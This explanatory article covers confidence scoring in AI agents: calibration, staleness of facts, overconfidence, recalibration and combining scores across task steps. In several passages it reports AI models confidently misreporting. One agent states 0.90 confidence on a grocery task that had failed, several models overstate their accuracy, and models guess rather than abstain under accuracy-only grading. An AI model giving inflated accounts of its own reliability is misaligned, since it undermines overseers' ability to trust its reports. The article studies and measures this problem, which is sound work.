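# Confidence scores and confidence decay in AI agents: when an ageing judgement should stop an automated decision

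## What a confidence score on an agent's output means

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model works through a task over many steps, calling tools, reading the results, keeping notes in a memory and picking the next action. Agents now change code, manage databases and handle bookings and refunds. Some of these actions are hard to undo, but an agent is of little use if a person has to approve every action. Many systems therefore attach a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1, to what the agent finds or proposes. If the score is high enough, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the software runs another check or escalates, pausing the action until a person decides. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a choice between acting, verifying and deferring. The confidence floor is the lowest score at which an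 action may proceed without a person.

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. This works with any commercial model because it needs no access to the model's internals. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked each time for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100. A model's stated confidence is the probability it reports for its own answer or action, before any correction.

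### What the number is about

A probability needs an event, and it is often unclear which event an agent's score belongs to.

The simplest output to score is a claim. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that stored a customer's shipping address sixty days ago with a confidence of 0.72. They argue that the agent should ship routine printed documents without a check but reconfirm the address before shipping a valuable item. The address is the same in both cases, so the agent can't use the address's score alone to decide whether to check.

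An action also depends on more than one claim. An order is right only if the part number, quantity, delivery address and price are all right and the buyer has the authority to spend the money. The order is therefore no more likely to be right than the least likely of these claims. If the price has a score of 0.99, the order's score should be no higher than 0.99 and may need to be far lower.

Whether the whole task will succeed is a separate question from whether the agent's individual observations are true. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) includes the record of an agent whose task was to order the week's groceries and put the delivery slot in the owner's calendar. The agent noted that every call to the software had returned success, that the cart matched the list and that the calendar event existed, and it stated a confidence of 0.90. All three observations may well have been true,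 but the task had failed because the agent had left the delivery slot out of its request and the date had defaulted to the same day.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) argues that the only sound target for an agent's score is whether the whole attempt succeeds. A long task can be completed in many ways, so it is often unclear what makes a single step correct, whereas the final outcome is clear. This argument is strong for a household robot in a simulated kitchen, where a wrong turn wastes a few moves, but weaker for a step that spends money, because somebody has to decide about that step before the task is over.

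Whether a claim is true, an action is right or a task succeeds is in each case a single yes-or-no outcome, so someone can later compare the score with the result. Other numbers that are called confidence, or are used in its place, can't be checked this way.

A confidence score can describe the reliability of a source. Xu (2026), in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gives every stored document a starting confidence by its type: 0.95 for an official database, 0.75 for a wiki page, 0.30 for a chat message. These are sensible defaults, but a chat message from the warehouse may be right about today's stock when the database is wrong. Xu's system then adjusts the score for age and users' corrections. It also raises the score slightly each time it retrieves the document, although retrieving a document doesn't check whether it is correct. The adjusted score has a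 quarter of the weight in a formula that ranks documents for retrieval. At that point it is a priority, because ranking depends only on the order of the documents, and a score can order them usefully without being the probability of anything.

A confidence score also differs from an agent's track record. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and separates it from the trust that a particular task demands. An agent can build a good reputation by accepting only easy jobs. *AgentReputation* (2026) proposes separate histories for separate kinds of work, so that a good record in debugging does not count towards security tasks. Public ratings can also be misleading. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements from three blockchains with such ratings, where a single top rating lifted the median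 rated agent above a trust threshold of 90. Submitting that rating on Ethereum cost about 5.5 US cents. A buying agent that based payment decisions directly on this score would have no limit on its potential losses.

A track record can still help estimate a probability. The method in *Confidence Comes from Experience* looks up similar past episodes in which the model stated a similar confidence, and counts how often the model was right. This history is relevant to the present case as long as the episodes really are similar.

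Suppose a company sets a floor of 0.95 for the probability that an order is right. If a developer applies the floor to a different kind of score, it no longer tests that probability. With Xu's source score, every fresh row of the official database passes and every new chat message fails, whatever they contain. With an agent's reputation of 95 out of 100, all of that agent's orders pass, including the strange ones.

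The standing directive of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement. Confidence in this sense depends on how much evidence there is, how good it is and how current it is. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence, and a research note from the National Intelligence University reports that senior readers were confused when assessments did so. The same distinction applies to agents. If one probability of 0.6 is drawn from a thousand past orders and another is little better than a guess, one new observation should move the second much further.

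Some designers respond by keeping the components of confidence separate. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes an architecture that lists eight, including data quality, model calibration and freshness, so that an average cannot hide a weak one. This helps whoever has to find out why a score is low, but the software still needs a probability to decide whether to send the order or hold it.

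### Calibration and discrimination

Once the event is clear, scores can be good in two ways. They are calibrated if about 90% of claims scored 0.9 are right, about 60% of claims scored 0.6 are right, and so on. They discriminate if right claims tend to score higher than wrong ones.

In an invented example, an agent makes ten claims, each saying that a particular part is in stock. It gives five of the claims a confidence score of 0.9, and four of those are right. It gives the other five a score of 0.7, and two of those are right, making six correct claims out of ten.

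The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and accuracy across groups of claims with similar scores, weighted by group size. The upper group has a gap of 0.1 (0.9 against 0.8) and the lower group a gap of 0.3 (0.7 against 0.4), so the ECE is 0.20. ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report a signed gap, the mean score minus the accuracy, which here is 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, so the agent is overconfident.

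The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong claim in which the right claim has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Six right and four wrong claims make 24 pairs. The right claim scores higher in 12, ties in 10 and scores lower in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right claim scores higher than every wrong one.

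The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better. For the ten claims, it is 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

Suppose every claim gets a score of 0.6 instead. The scores are then perfectly calibrated, because exactly 60% of the claims are right, but they don't distinguish one claim from another. A third option is to keep the agent's two groups and change their scores to each group's recorded accuracy, 0.8 and 0.4.

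| Scores for the same ten claims | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own: 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Constant: 0.6 for all | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Corrected: 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

The constant score beats the agent's own scores on ECE and, narrowly, on the Brier score, but it is useless for deciding which claims a person should review. Every claim gets the same score, so for any floor the software either acts on all ten or sends all ten to a person. With the corrected scores and a floor of 0.75, the software acts on five claims, four of them right, and sends the other five to a person, three of them wrong.

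*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about constant scores and cites a standard decomposition that explains the last column. The Brier score equals a term for miscalibration, minus a term for how well the scores separate good cases from bad, plus a term that depends only on how often claims are right overall. For the agent's own scores, that is 0.05 − 0.04 + 0.24. Correction removes the 0.05 but does not change the 0.04. It can fix the values of the scores, but if an agent gives good and bad claims the same number, correcting that number cannot separate them.

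A score corrected against recorded outcomes in this way is called calibrated confidence. The correction above looks better than it should because it is tested on the same ten claims used to set it. In practice, it has to hold on new cases. Lin and colleagues note that the number of groups used to calculate ECE is a free choice, and that changing it can change which of two methods looks better.

A useless constant score can also do better than a model's own confidence scores. On four-choice questions, someone who guesses blindly and states 0.25 every time has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested had worse (higher) scores.

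Calibration and discrimination do not always improve together. Rabanser and colleagues compared models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 and found noticeably better calibration in the recent ones. Discrimination had also generally improved on simulated customer service, but not on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that require web browsing and work with files, where it was worse in some of the newest models. However, they asked for the score after the agent had finished its task, and a confidence floor can only be applied if the score is available before the agent acts.

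### Stale and outdated

All these measures compare a claim with the truth at one moment. A claim that was correct then can become false later if the facts change.

A fact is stale when it is too old to rely on without a new check, whether or not it has changed. It is outdated when it is no longer true. A supplier's registered address may be three years old and still correct, while a stock count can be false after a minute because another customer has bought the last unit. The IETF's *HTTP Caching*, the internet standard for stored copies of web pages, reflects this difference by allowing a cache that has lost contact with the original server to serve a stale copy in some circumstances.

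Communications engineers have put the two ideas into formulas. Maatouk, Kriouile and colleagues (2019), in *The Age of Incorrect Information*, consider a monitor that receives updates about a remote machine. The standard measure, the age of information, is the time since the sender generated the latest update that arrived. It grows even while the monitor's picture is perfectly correct. They propose a clock that runs only during error:

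(t − V) × 1[estimate ≠ truth]

Here t is the present time, V is the last moment at which the monitor's estimate was correct, and the bracket equals 1 when the estimate is wrong and 0 otherwise. A machine that has been overheating unnoticed for an hour therefore counts as worse than one that began to overheat a minute ago. In their setting, the sender knows both the machine's true state and the monitor's estimate. A purchasing agent, like the monitor, can read the age of its information from a timestamp but has to check again to learn whether the information is wrong, so age is used as a proxy for error. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent system that by default halves the confidence of a stored fact every 30 days, even with no evidence that the fact has changed.

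Research on agent memory often uses "stale" for both conditions, so some results are easy to misread. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 scenarios in which a later observation implicitly invalidates an earlier memory. In the terms above, those memories are outdated, though some may be quite recent. The best model tested reached 55.2% accuracy.

An outdated fact can mislead an agent that also has the correct one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models by giving them a question and four numbered statements, with the instruction that a higher number replaces a lower one. When the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the old version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for one model and 87.8%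 for the other, even though the current fact was still there. The paper acknowledges a flaw in the experiment: the "old" facts often matched real-world knowledge and the "new" ones contradicted it, so the models may have been falling back on what they had learned in training.

### A purchasing example

The following case is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

An agent buys spare parts for a factory. It finds a part on a supplier's website with a certain price and delivery date, and records the claim "available on the quoted terms" with a stated confidence of 0.99. The order waits for the rest of a batch and goes out some days later.

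Meanwhile the terms may lapse. The change rate is the probability per unit of time that a fact which held until now stops holding. For these terms it is 0.01 a day, however long they have stood, and lapsed terms do not come back. These assumptions fit a supplier who may change a price on any day without notice, but not a quote with a printed expiry date, which will probably hold until that date and will not hold after it.

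A wrong order costs the factory 500 euros, whether the terms lapsed or the agent misread them. Review by a person costs 25 euros, and an automatic recheck of whether the terms on the supplier's page still hold costs 2. In the simplest version, the reviewer and the recheck are always correct, and an order they stop costs nothing further. The example also assumes that everything else about the order is correct, so the order is right exactly when the claim is true. Without that last assumption, it would be a mistake to compare the 0.99 with the floor, because the 0.99 would apply to the claim and the floor to the order.

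The 0.99 is only the model's own figure for its own claim, so the first question is whether it was ever right. If it was, the next question is what the score should be on the day the order is sent. The software then has to use that updated score to decide whether to send the order, recheck the page or pass the decision to a person.

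## Why a model's stated confidence is unreliable

The purchasing agent's 0.99 is a number the model wrote when the software prompted it for one. Software can score a claim in other ways, but each measures something slightly different from the chance that the claim is true. After training, models also tend to give scores that are too high.

### How software scores a single answer

A model generates its confidence score the same way it generates the rest of its reply, by predicting likely text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. Models do tend to favour round numbers, as people do. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026). On one task,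 91% of the scores from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Stated scores also may not behave like probabilities. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) presented each option of a four-choice question in turn as the answer and asked models how likely it was to be right. Only one option can be right, so the four scores should add up to 100%. When the option appeared as the model's own answer, the scores added up to between about 198% and 315% on average, depending on how they were obtained.

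A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "C" can serve as the confidence in answer C. Many commercial providers restrict access to these numbers. Token probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is, which is often a poor guide to whether it is true. If a model can write a delivery date as "14 October" or "October 14th", the probability is split between the two forms, even though they mean the same date.

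Written reasoning causes the opposite error. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" is almost certain to follow, however bad the reasoning was. Michael and colleagues ran into this problem with their plan to compare token probabilities with the correct answers.

A variant shows the model a finished answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token "true". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this on six chat models with downloadable weights, and in all six it gave a lower ECE than asking for a percentage. However, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which asking for a number could beat token probabilities. A developer therefore has to compare the methods on their own model and questions.

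Sampling puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and counts how often the answers agree. The software first has to group the answers that mean the same thing. Suppose ten replies about a delivery date contain "14 October" five times, "October 14th" three times and "21 October" twice. The most common answer has a share of 0.5 if the replies are grouped by wording and 0.8 if they are grouped by meaning. The spread can also be summarised by entropy, which is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of each group. Entropy is 0 when all replies agree, and here it is 1.03 by wording and 0.50 by meaning.

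Agreement shows that an answer is stable, but a model can make the same mistake every time. *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that on one dataset about 65% of the wrong answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had a sampling score above 0.9. If a supplier's page lists prices without tax and a purchasing agent overlooks the note saying so, ten readings of the page will probably give the same wrong price.

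A separate judge is a second model, or the same model in a fresh conversation, that reads the question and the answer and scores the answer. A second look probably helps. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) found in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that models often write proofs with faulty steps that the same models reject when shown them in isolation.

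But a judge can share the weaknesses of the model it checks, even if another company built it. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave the same 41 questions to models from six companies, and they tended to fail on the same ones. The average correlation between two models' results was 0.43, or 0.21 under a provisional rescoring. The audit also gives a small example of lenient judging. A person checked 34 of the answers that an automated second review had upgraded from wrong to right, and 4 should not have been upgraded.

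A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a model's answer is right. It reads the network's internal activations, the numbers computed while producing the answer, so it doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself. A probe needs access to those activations and, for training, a set of answers already marked right or wrong. It may not work on questions unlike the ones it was trained on.

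Of these methods, perhaps only a judge with its own sources can detect errors that originate outside the agent. Lin and colleagues point out that part of an agent's uncertainty comes from its tools and surroundings, and that the agent can't estimate this part by introspection. If the supplier's page is wrong, the agent can read it correctly and still score highly on every measure.

### Where the overconfidence comes from

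A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. This is some reason to expect decent calibration at this stage, and early studies found it. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues reported that language models could to some extent evaluate their own answers. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 described a pre-trained model that was well calibrated but became less so with later training.

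Much of that later training uses human preferences. People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which one they will choose, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. A confident reply can win the comparison even if it is wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues in which reward models often gave higher scores to confident replies, regardless of correctness.

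In their own experiment, they tested the six open-weight models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 disciplines, before and after this later training. They used the token probabilities of the answers as the measure of confidence. On average, accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1. Formatting the questions as a chat added another 2.7 points of ECE.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites an account by Xie and colleagues in which models that learn by imitating example answers tend towards calibrated confidence, while several methods of optimising for a reward make them overconfident. If that is right, rewarding correct answers can cause overconfidence, as rewarding preferred answers can, when the reward doesn't depend on how sure the model was.

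Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with a chance q of guessing right can expect q points from a guess and none from abstaining, so guessing never lowers its expected score. Kalai and colleagues made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). If a wrong answer instead loses a point, the expected score from a guess is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, so guessing beats abstaining only when q is above one half.

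*AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong guesses, which changes how models rank. Artificial Analysis runs the test and publishes the results in *All evaluations*, where Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest plain accuracy, at 68%. With the penalty, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. The test covers recent models, but it measures whether a model abstains when it should. Models don't state a probability in this test, so the results can't show whether answers given with a confidence of 0.99 are correct 99% of the time.

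Anthropic found the same trade-off in its own tests. When answering factual questions from memory, its Claude Mythos 5.1 model abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers but also more wrong ones. Anthropic also reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

An agent that scores its own proposals is also likely to favour them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's, then asked the model how confident it was in the answer. On MMLU, the six models gave a percentage 18 points higher on average when the answer was in their own turn. When they chose a phrase between "very low" and "very high" instead, the difference was 27 points. GPT-5.2 had the same bias, at 11 points for percentages and 22 for phrases. The size of the bias varies between models,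 and for the larger Llama 3.1 model the percentages differed by only 1.5 points.

This is the opposite of what one would expect if models mainly tended to agree with the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model implicitly treats an answer as reliable because it appears to have generated it. Whether or not this interpretation is correct, the software can present the agent's claim as if a user had supplied it, and then ask for the score. This reduced ECE in nearly all of their comparisons and requires no retraining.

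### What measurements from 2026 found

The six models in Sánchez's audit worked as analysts, with search and programming tools, on a folder of invented finance and insurance documents. Each model answered the 41 questions three times and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer. The folder held only the documents containing the answer in the clean condition, and the whole collection in the buried condition. The table shows the answers to which each model gave a confidence of 90 or above, which were the majority in every case.

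| Model | Clean: answers at 90+ | Mean score | Right | Buried: answers at 90+ | Mean score | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 123 | 98.5 | 82.9% | 118 | 98.4 | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 122 | 99.9 | 85.2% | 103 | 99.0 | 79.6% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 104 | 97.6 | 85.6% | 101 | 97.4 | 78.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97 | 94.5 | 94.8% | 81 | 93.5 | 88.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98 | 94.8 | 92.9% | 85 | 93.1 | 91.8% |
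| Qwen3.8-Max | 105 | 94.4 | 95.2% | 76 | 94.0 | 93.4% |

On clean evidence, the top scores of Fable 5, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max were accurate to within two points. The other three models' top scores were 12 to 16 points too high. Burying the evidence made Fable 5 mildly overconfident but hardly affected Qwen3.8-Max.

These differences affect how many errors a confidence floor catches. GPT-5.6-sol scored all 123 of its clean answers at 90 or above, so a floor of 0.9 would have let every one through, including 21 wrong ones. Qwen3.8-Max scored 18 clean answers below 90, so the same floor would have stopped those, including 11 of its 16 wrong answers.

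The gaps in the table may be somewhat too large. Sánchez's automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because they used an unlisted form, such as a date in a different format. Accepting such equivalents changed 46 of about 1,470 verdicts, all from wrong to right. Two of the 41 questions were also faulty. With so few questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of at least 7 points either way. The audit therefore does not rank the models, but a gap of 15 points is hard to explain by chance alone.

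In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the overconfident models in that audit, tied with Claude Opus 4.6 for the best Brier score, 0.103. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The choice of questions may partly explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro did better here than in the audit. A quarter of the questions ask for facts a model cannot know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, and models tended to give their answers to these 25% confidence, the value of a blind guess. A folder of business documents contains no such obvious sign that a model should be unsure.

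The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so a good score does not prove good calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had given every answer a confidence of 0.827, its Brier score would have been 0.827 × 0.173, or 0.143. Varying its confidence lowered that by 0.04. One human volunteer, who took the same test with internet access and a minute per question, was right only 70.5% of the time. Constant confidence would have given this person a Brier score of 0.208, but they achieved 0.105. The volunteer's improvement was more than twice the model's, though one person is a weak baseline.

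Arkoudas and Batzoglou measured calibration on a task where a program can check the answers. They gave 24 models 200 formal proofs, each missing a stretch of steps, and asked for those steps and a confidence from 1 to 5. They converted the five levels to probabilities: 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had an expected calibration error of 0.12, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.13. All the others were above 0.2, and some were above 0.4. The conversion may account for part of the error, since a model's 4 out of 5 need not mean 0.75.

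The worst cases include more than 150 gaps that DeepSeek-V3 wrongly declared impossible to fill, with a median confidence of 4. More accurate models weren't always better calibrated. Gemini 3 Pro filled 62% of the gaps correctly, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.5, but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.27.

The same experiment provides some of the best evidence for stated confidence. When GPT-5.2 gave the highest confidence level, its accuracy was within 0.01 of the assigned 0.95, and Claude Opus 4.5's was within 0.05. A rule that accepted only top-level answers from GPT-5.2 would have worked well on these proofs, even though the model's accuracy at another level was about 0.5 away from the assigned value. For a confidence floor, accuracy at the top of the scale matters more than the average over all levels, because those answers go through without a person checking them.

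Reliable confidence on one task is weak evidence of reliable confidence on another. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested six frontier models on recognising a teenager's writing and found that, for five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether an answer was right or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed consistently between models, so a high score mostly indicated which model had produced it.

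### Correcting the scores

A developer can use records of past answers to correct a model's scores without changing the model. One way is to replace each score with the accuracy of its group, as with the ten claims about parts in stock, but this requires plenty of answers in every group.

Temperature scaling needs fewer recorded outcomes because it fits a single number. It converts a score p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), divides them by a constant T, and converts the result back into a probability. The developer chooses the T that best fits the recorded outcomes. With T = 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91, 0.90 becomes 0.75, and 0.50 stays the same.

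Temperature scaling changes the scores but keeps them in the same order, so it doesn't change the AUROC. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026), temperature scaling cut a small Llama model's ECE from 0.386 to 0.154 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, while the AUROC remained 0.794. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, the same model had an ECE of only 0.046 before any correction, but its AUROC was 0.532, barely better than chance.

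Recalibration helps most when confidence scores are far too high but are still higher for answers that are more likely to be right. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of resolving, and then had it try to resolve them. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its average forecast was a 61.7% chance of success, but it resolved only 9 (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for giving every problem a 50% chance.

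Yet the AUROC was 0.714. The model resolved 4 of the 17 problems with a forecast of 0.75 or more, and 5 of the other 70. These were forecasts about weeks of work, and overconfidence about whole tasks has causes of its own, but the correction works the same way. The eight problems with forecasts in the 0.80s had an average forecast of 0.83, and the model resolved three of them, so their corrected score would be 0.38. Eight cases are too few to estimate a probability precisely, and the highest group contained only one problem.

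A correction that fits one mixture of questions can fail on another, because overconfidence depends on difficulty. Across all the question sets used by Michael and colleagues, models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. To vary difficulty alone, the researchers asked models to guess a person's age at death from the person's sex and an age already reached, and to state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. They took the true probability from US life tables. The models were overconfident about guesses within one year, stating 34.2% on average when the true figure was 9.6%, and underconfident about guesses within 20 years, stating 80.5% when the true figure was 92.0%.

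Like models, people become less confident as questions get harder, but not by enough. Lowering all of a model's scores by a fixed amount would make them more accurate on hard questions but less accurate on easy ones. The problem was much smaller in reasoning models, whose stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. Difficulty can also change after an agent goes into use, so a correction that worked at first needs checking later.

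Training can change the scores at the source. Suppose a model has a probability q of answering a question correctly and states a confidence p. Its expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on p, so the model does best by stating p = q. Rewarding a low Brier score therefore encourages accurate confidence, whereas ordinary grading ignores confidence.

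*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes one way to train a model to state its confidence accurately. The model states its chance of success before it answers. The trainer then samples several answers to the same question, counts how many are right, and applies a proper scoring rule to the stated chance. If 7 of 10 answers are right, a stated chance of 0.7 scores best. The method requires questions with known answers, and what the model learns may not carry over to unfamiliar questions. Arkoudas and Batzoglou believe the three best-calibrated models on their proofs almost certainly had an extra training signal that tied confidence to correctness, but they infer this from the results.

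Training could in principle teach a model to give different numbers to cases that now receive the same one, which recalibration can't do. The factory in the purchasing example uses a commercial model that it can't retrain, so it has to rely on its records. Suppose these records contain 1,000 claims of "available on the quoted terms", all with a stated confidence of 0.99. An employee compared each claim with the supplier's terms on the day the agent made it, before the terms had time to change, and 950 were right. Recalibration replaces 0.99 with 0.95, which is correct on average.

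But the agent was right on 792 of the 800 plain pages (99%), which had one price and one delivery date, and on only 158 of the 200 complicated pages (79%), which had several versions of the part or a table of discounts. After the correction, all 1,000 claims still share a score of 0.95, so the AUROC stays at 0.5. If the floor is just below 0.95, the software sends all the orders, including the 42 wrong ones from complicated pages. If the floor is just above 0.95, a person has to review all 1,000, including the 792 correct ones from plain pages.

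To separate the two groups, the factory needs information that the score does not contain. It could sample several readings of each page, which would help if the readings disagree more often on complicated pages. More simply, it could record the kind of page and recalibrate each kind separately, giving 0.99 for plain pages and 0.79 for complicated ones. The part in the running example comes from a plain page, so its calibrated confidence is 0.99 on the day the agent reads the terms.

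## Combining confidence over the steps of a task

The score of 0.99 for the part from the plain page covers only its availability on the quoted terms. An order also depends on the part number, the quantity, the delivery address and the buyer's authority. Suppose the agent has a calibrated confidence of 0.99 in each of these five claims. Multiplying the scores gives 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. This equals the chance of a correct order only if the claims are independent, meaning that an error in one does not change the chance of an error in another.

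### Why accurate steps don't give an accurate whole

Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem using an agent that takes two steps, where a single flip of a fair coin decides whether they work. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, each succeeds half the time, so a score of 0.5 for each is perfectly calibrated. The product of the scores is 0.25, but the task succeeds whenever the coin lands heads, so its true chance of success is 0.5. If instead the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, scores of 0.5 are still perfectly calibrated and their product is still 0.25, but the task never succeeds.

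For two steps that succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the general formula is

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. With the coin, the second term is 0.25ρ, so the total runs from 0 when ρ is −1 to 0.5 when ρ is 1. The step scores contain no information about ρ. With more than two steps, even the correlation between every pair is not enough to determine the total.

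Multiplying the scores for each step gives the chance that the whole task succeeds if each score is the chance that its step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. Suppose an agent reads a part's price and delivery date from the same page, and each is right 90% of the time. The errors often share a cause, such as looking at the wrong version of the part, so when the price is right, the date is right 98% of the time. The chance that both are right is 0.9 × 0.98, or about 0.88, whereas multiplying the two 90% scores gives 0.81. The 98% is hard to find out because the agent's stated confidence in the date may not be conditional on the price being right.

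Lin and colleagues measured how strongly errors are linked in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, giving agents up to 50 steps. They counted a step as correct if it did not lengthen the remaining route to the goal, according to a planning program. For the small open model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the average accuracy of the first 20 steps gave 0.49, but the actual chance of completing them without an error was 0.62. For all 50 steps, the product was 0.14 and the actual figure was 0.27. Errors tended to occur in the same attempts, so more attempts were error-free than the product implies.

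Linked errors of this kind make the product too low, but overconfidence at individual steps makes it too high, and the second effect can be larger. If four independent steps each have a score of 0.95 but are right only 80% of the time, the product of the scores is 0.81 and the true chance is 0.41, so the gap grows from 0.15 at each step to 0.40 for the whole task. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions. The ECE was between 0.16 and 0.20 for single answers, and between 0.36 and 0.53 for whole chains when they multiplied the scores. In the one condition where errors were measurably linked, overconfidence at the steps accounted for 0.468 of the error and the link for only 0.048. Step scores therefore need correcting before they are multiplied.

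The product rule also assumes that one failed step ruins the task, but agents often notice a mistake and try again. Suppose each of two steps works 90% of the time, and the agent always notices a failure and retries once with the same chance of success. Each step then succeeds 99% of the time and the task 98% of the time, whereas multiplying the original scores gives 81%.

Real repairs are less effective than that. In the ALFWorld attempts that contained an error, the remaining route returned to its earlier length about 60% of the time for both models tested, but only 10% of those attempts succeeded for Qwen3.5-9B and 8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agents spent undoing the damage. The agents' confidence also gave little warning of errors. Qwen's first error came about a third of the way through an attempt on average, and its mean stated confidence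 in that step was 0.86.

One way to account for repair is to count a step as correct whenever the task can still succeed afterwards. A mistake that the agent can undo is then no longer a failure, and multiplying the steps' chances of being correct gives the task's chance of success. But nobody can observe during a task whether it can still succeed, so that has to be estimated, which is the original problem.

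### Product, mean and weakest link

Even without knowing how errors are linked, one can calculate the range in which the combined confidence must lie. *AI-Assisted Engineering Should Track the Epistemic Status and Temporal Validity* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) gives the example of a team that decides to store its website's session data in Redis, a database. The decision is sound only if three pieces of evidence all hold: a speed test (score 0.95), a traffic forecast from a blog post (0.70), and the maker's documentation (0.90).

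If we read these scores as probabilities, the premises have failure chances of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.10. If no two premises ever fail together, the chance that at least one fails is the sum, 0.45, so all three hold with a probability of 0.55. That probability rises to 0.70 if the speed test and the documentation are wrong only when the forecast is wrong too, and it can take any value in between.

| Rule | Result | What it means if all three premises must hold |
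|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.85 | Higher than the chance can possibly be |
| Minimum | 0.70 | The highest possible chance |
| Product | 0.60 | The chance if the premises are independent |
| One minus the sum of the failure chances | 0.55 | The lowest possible chance |

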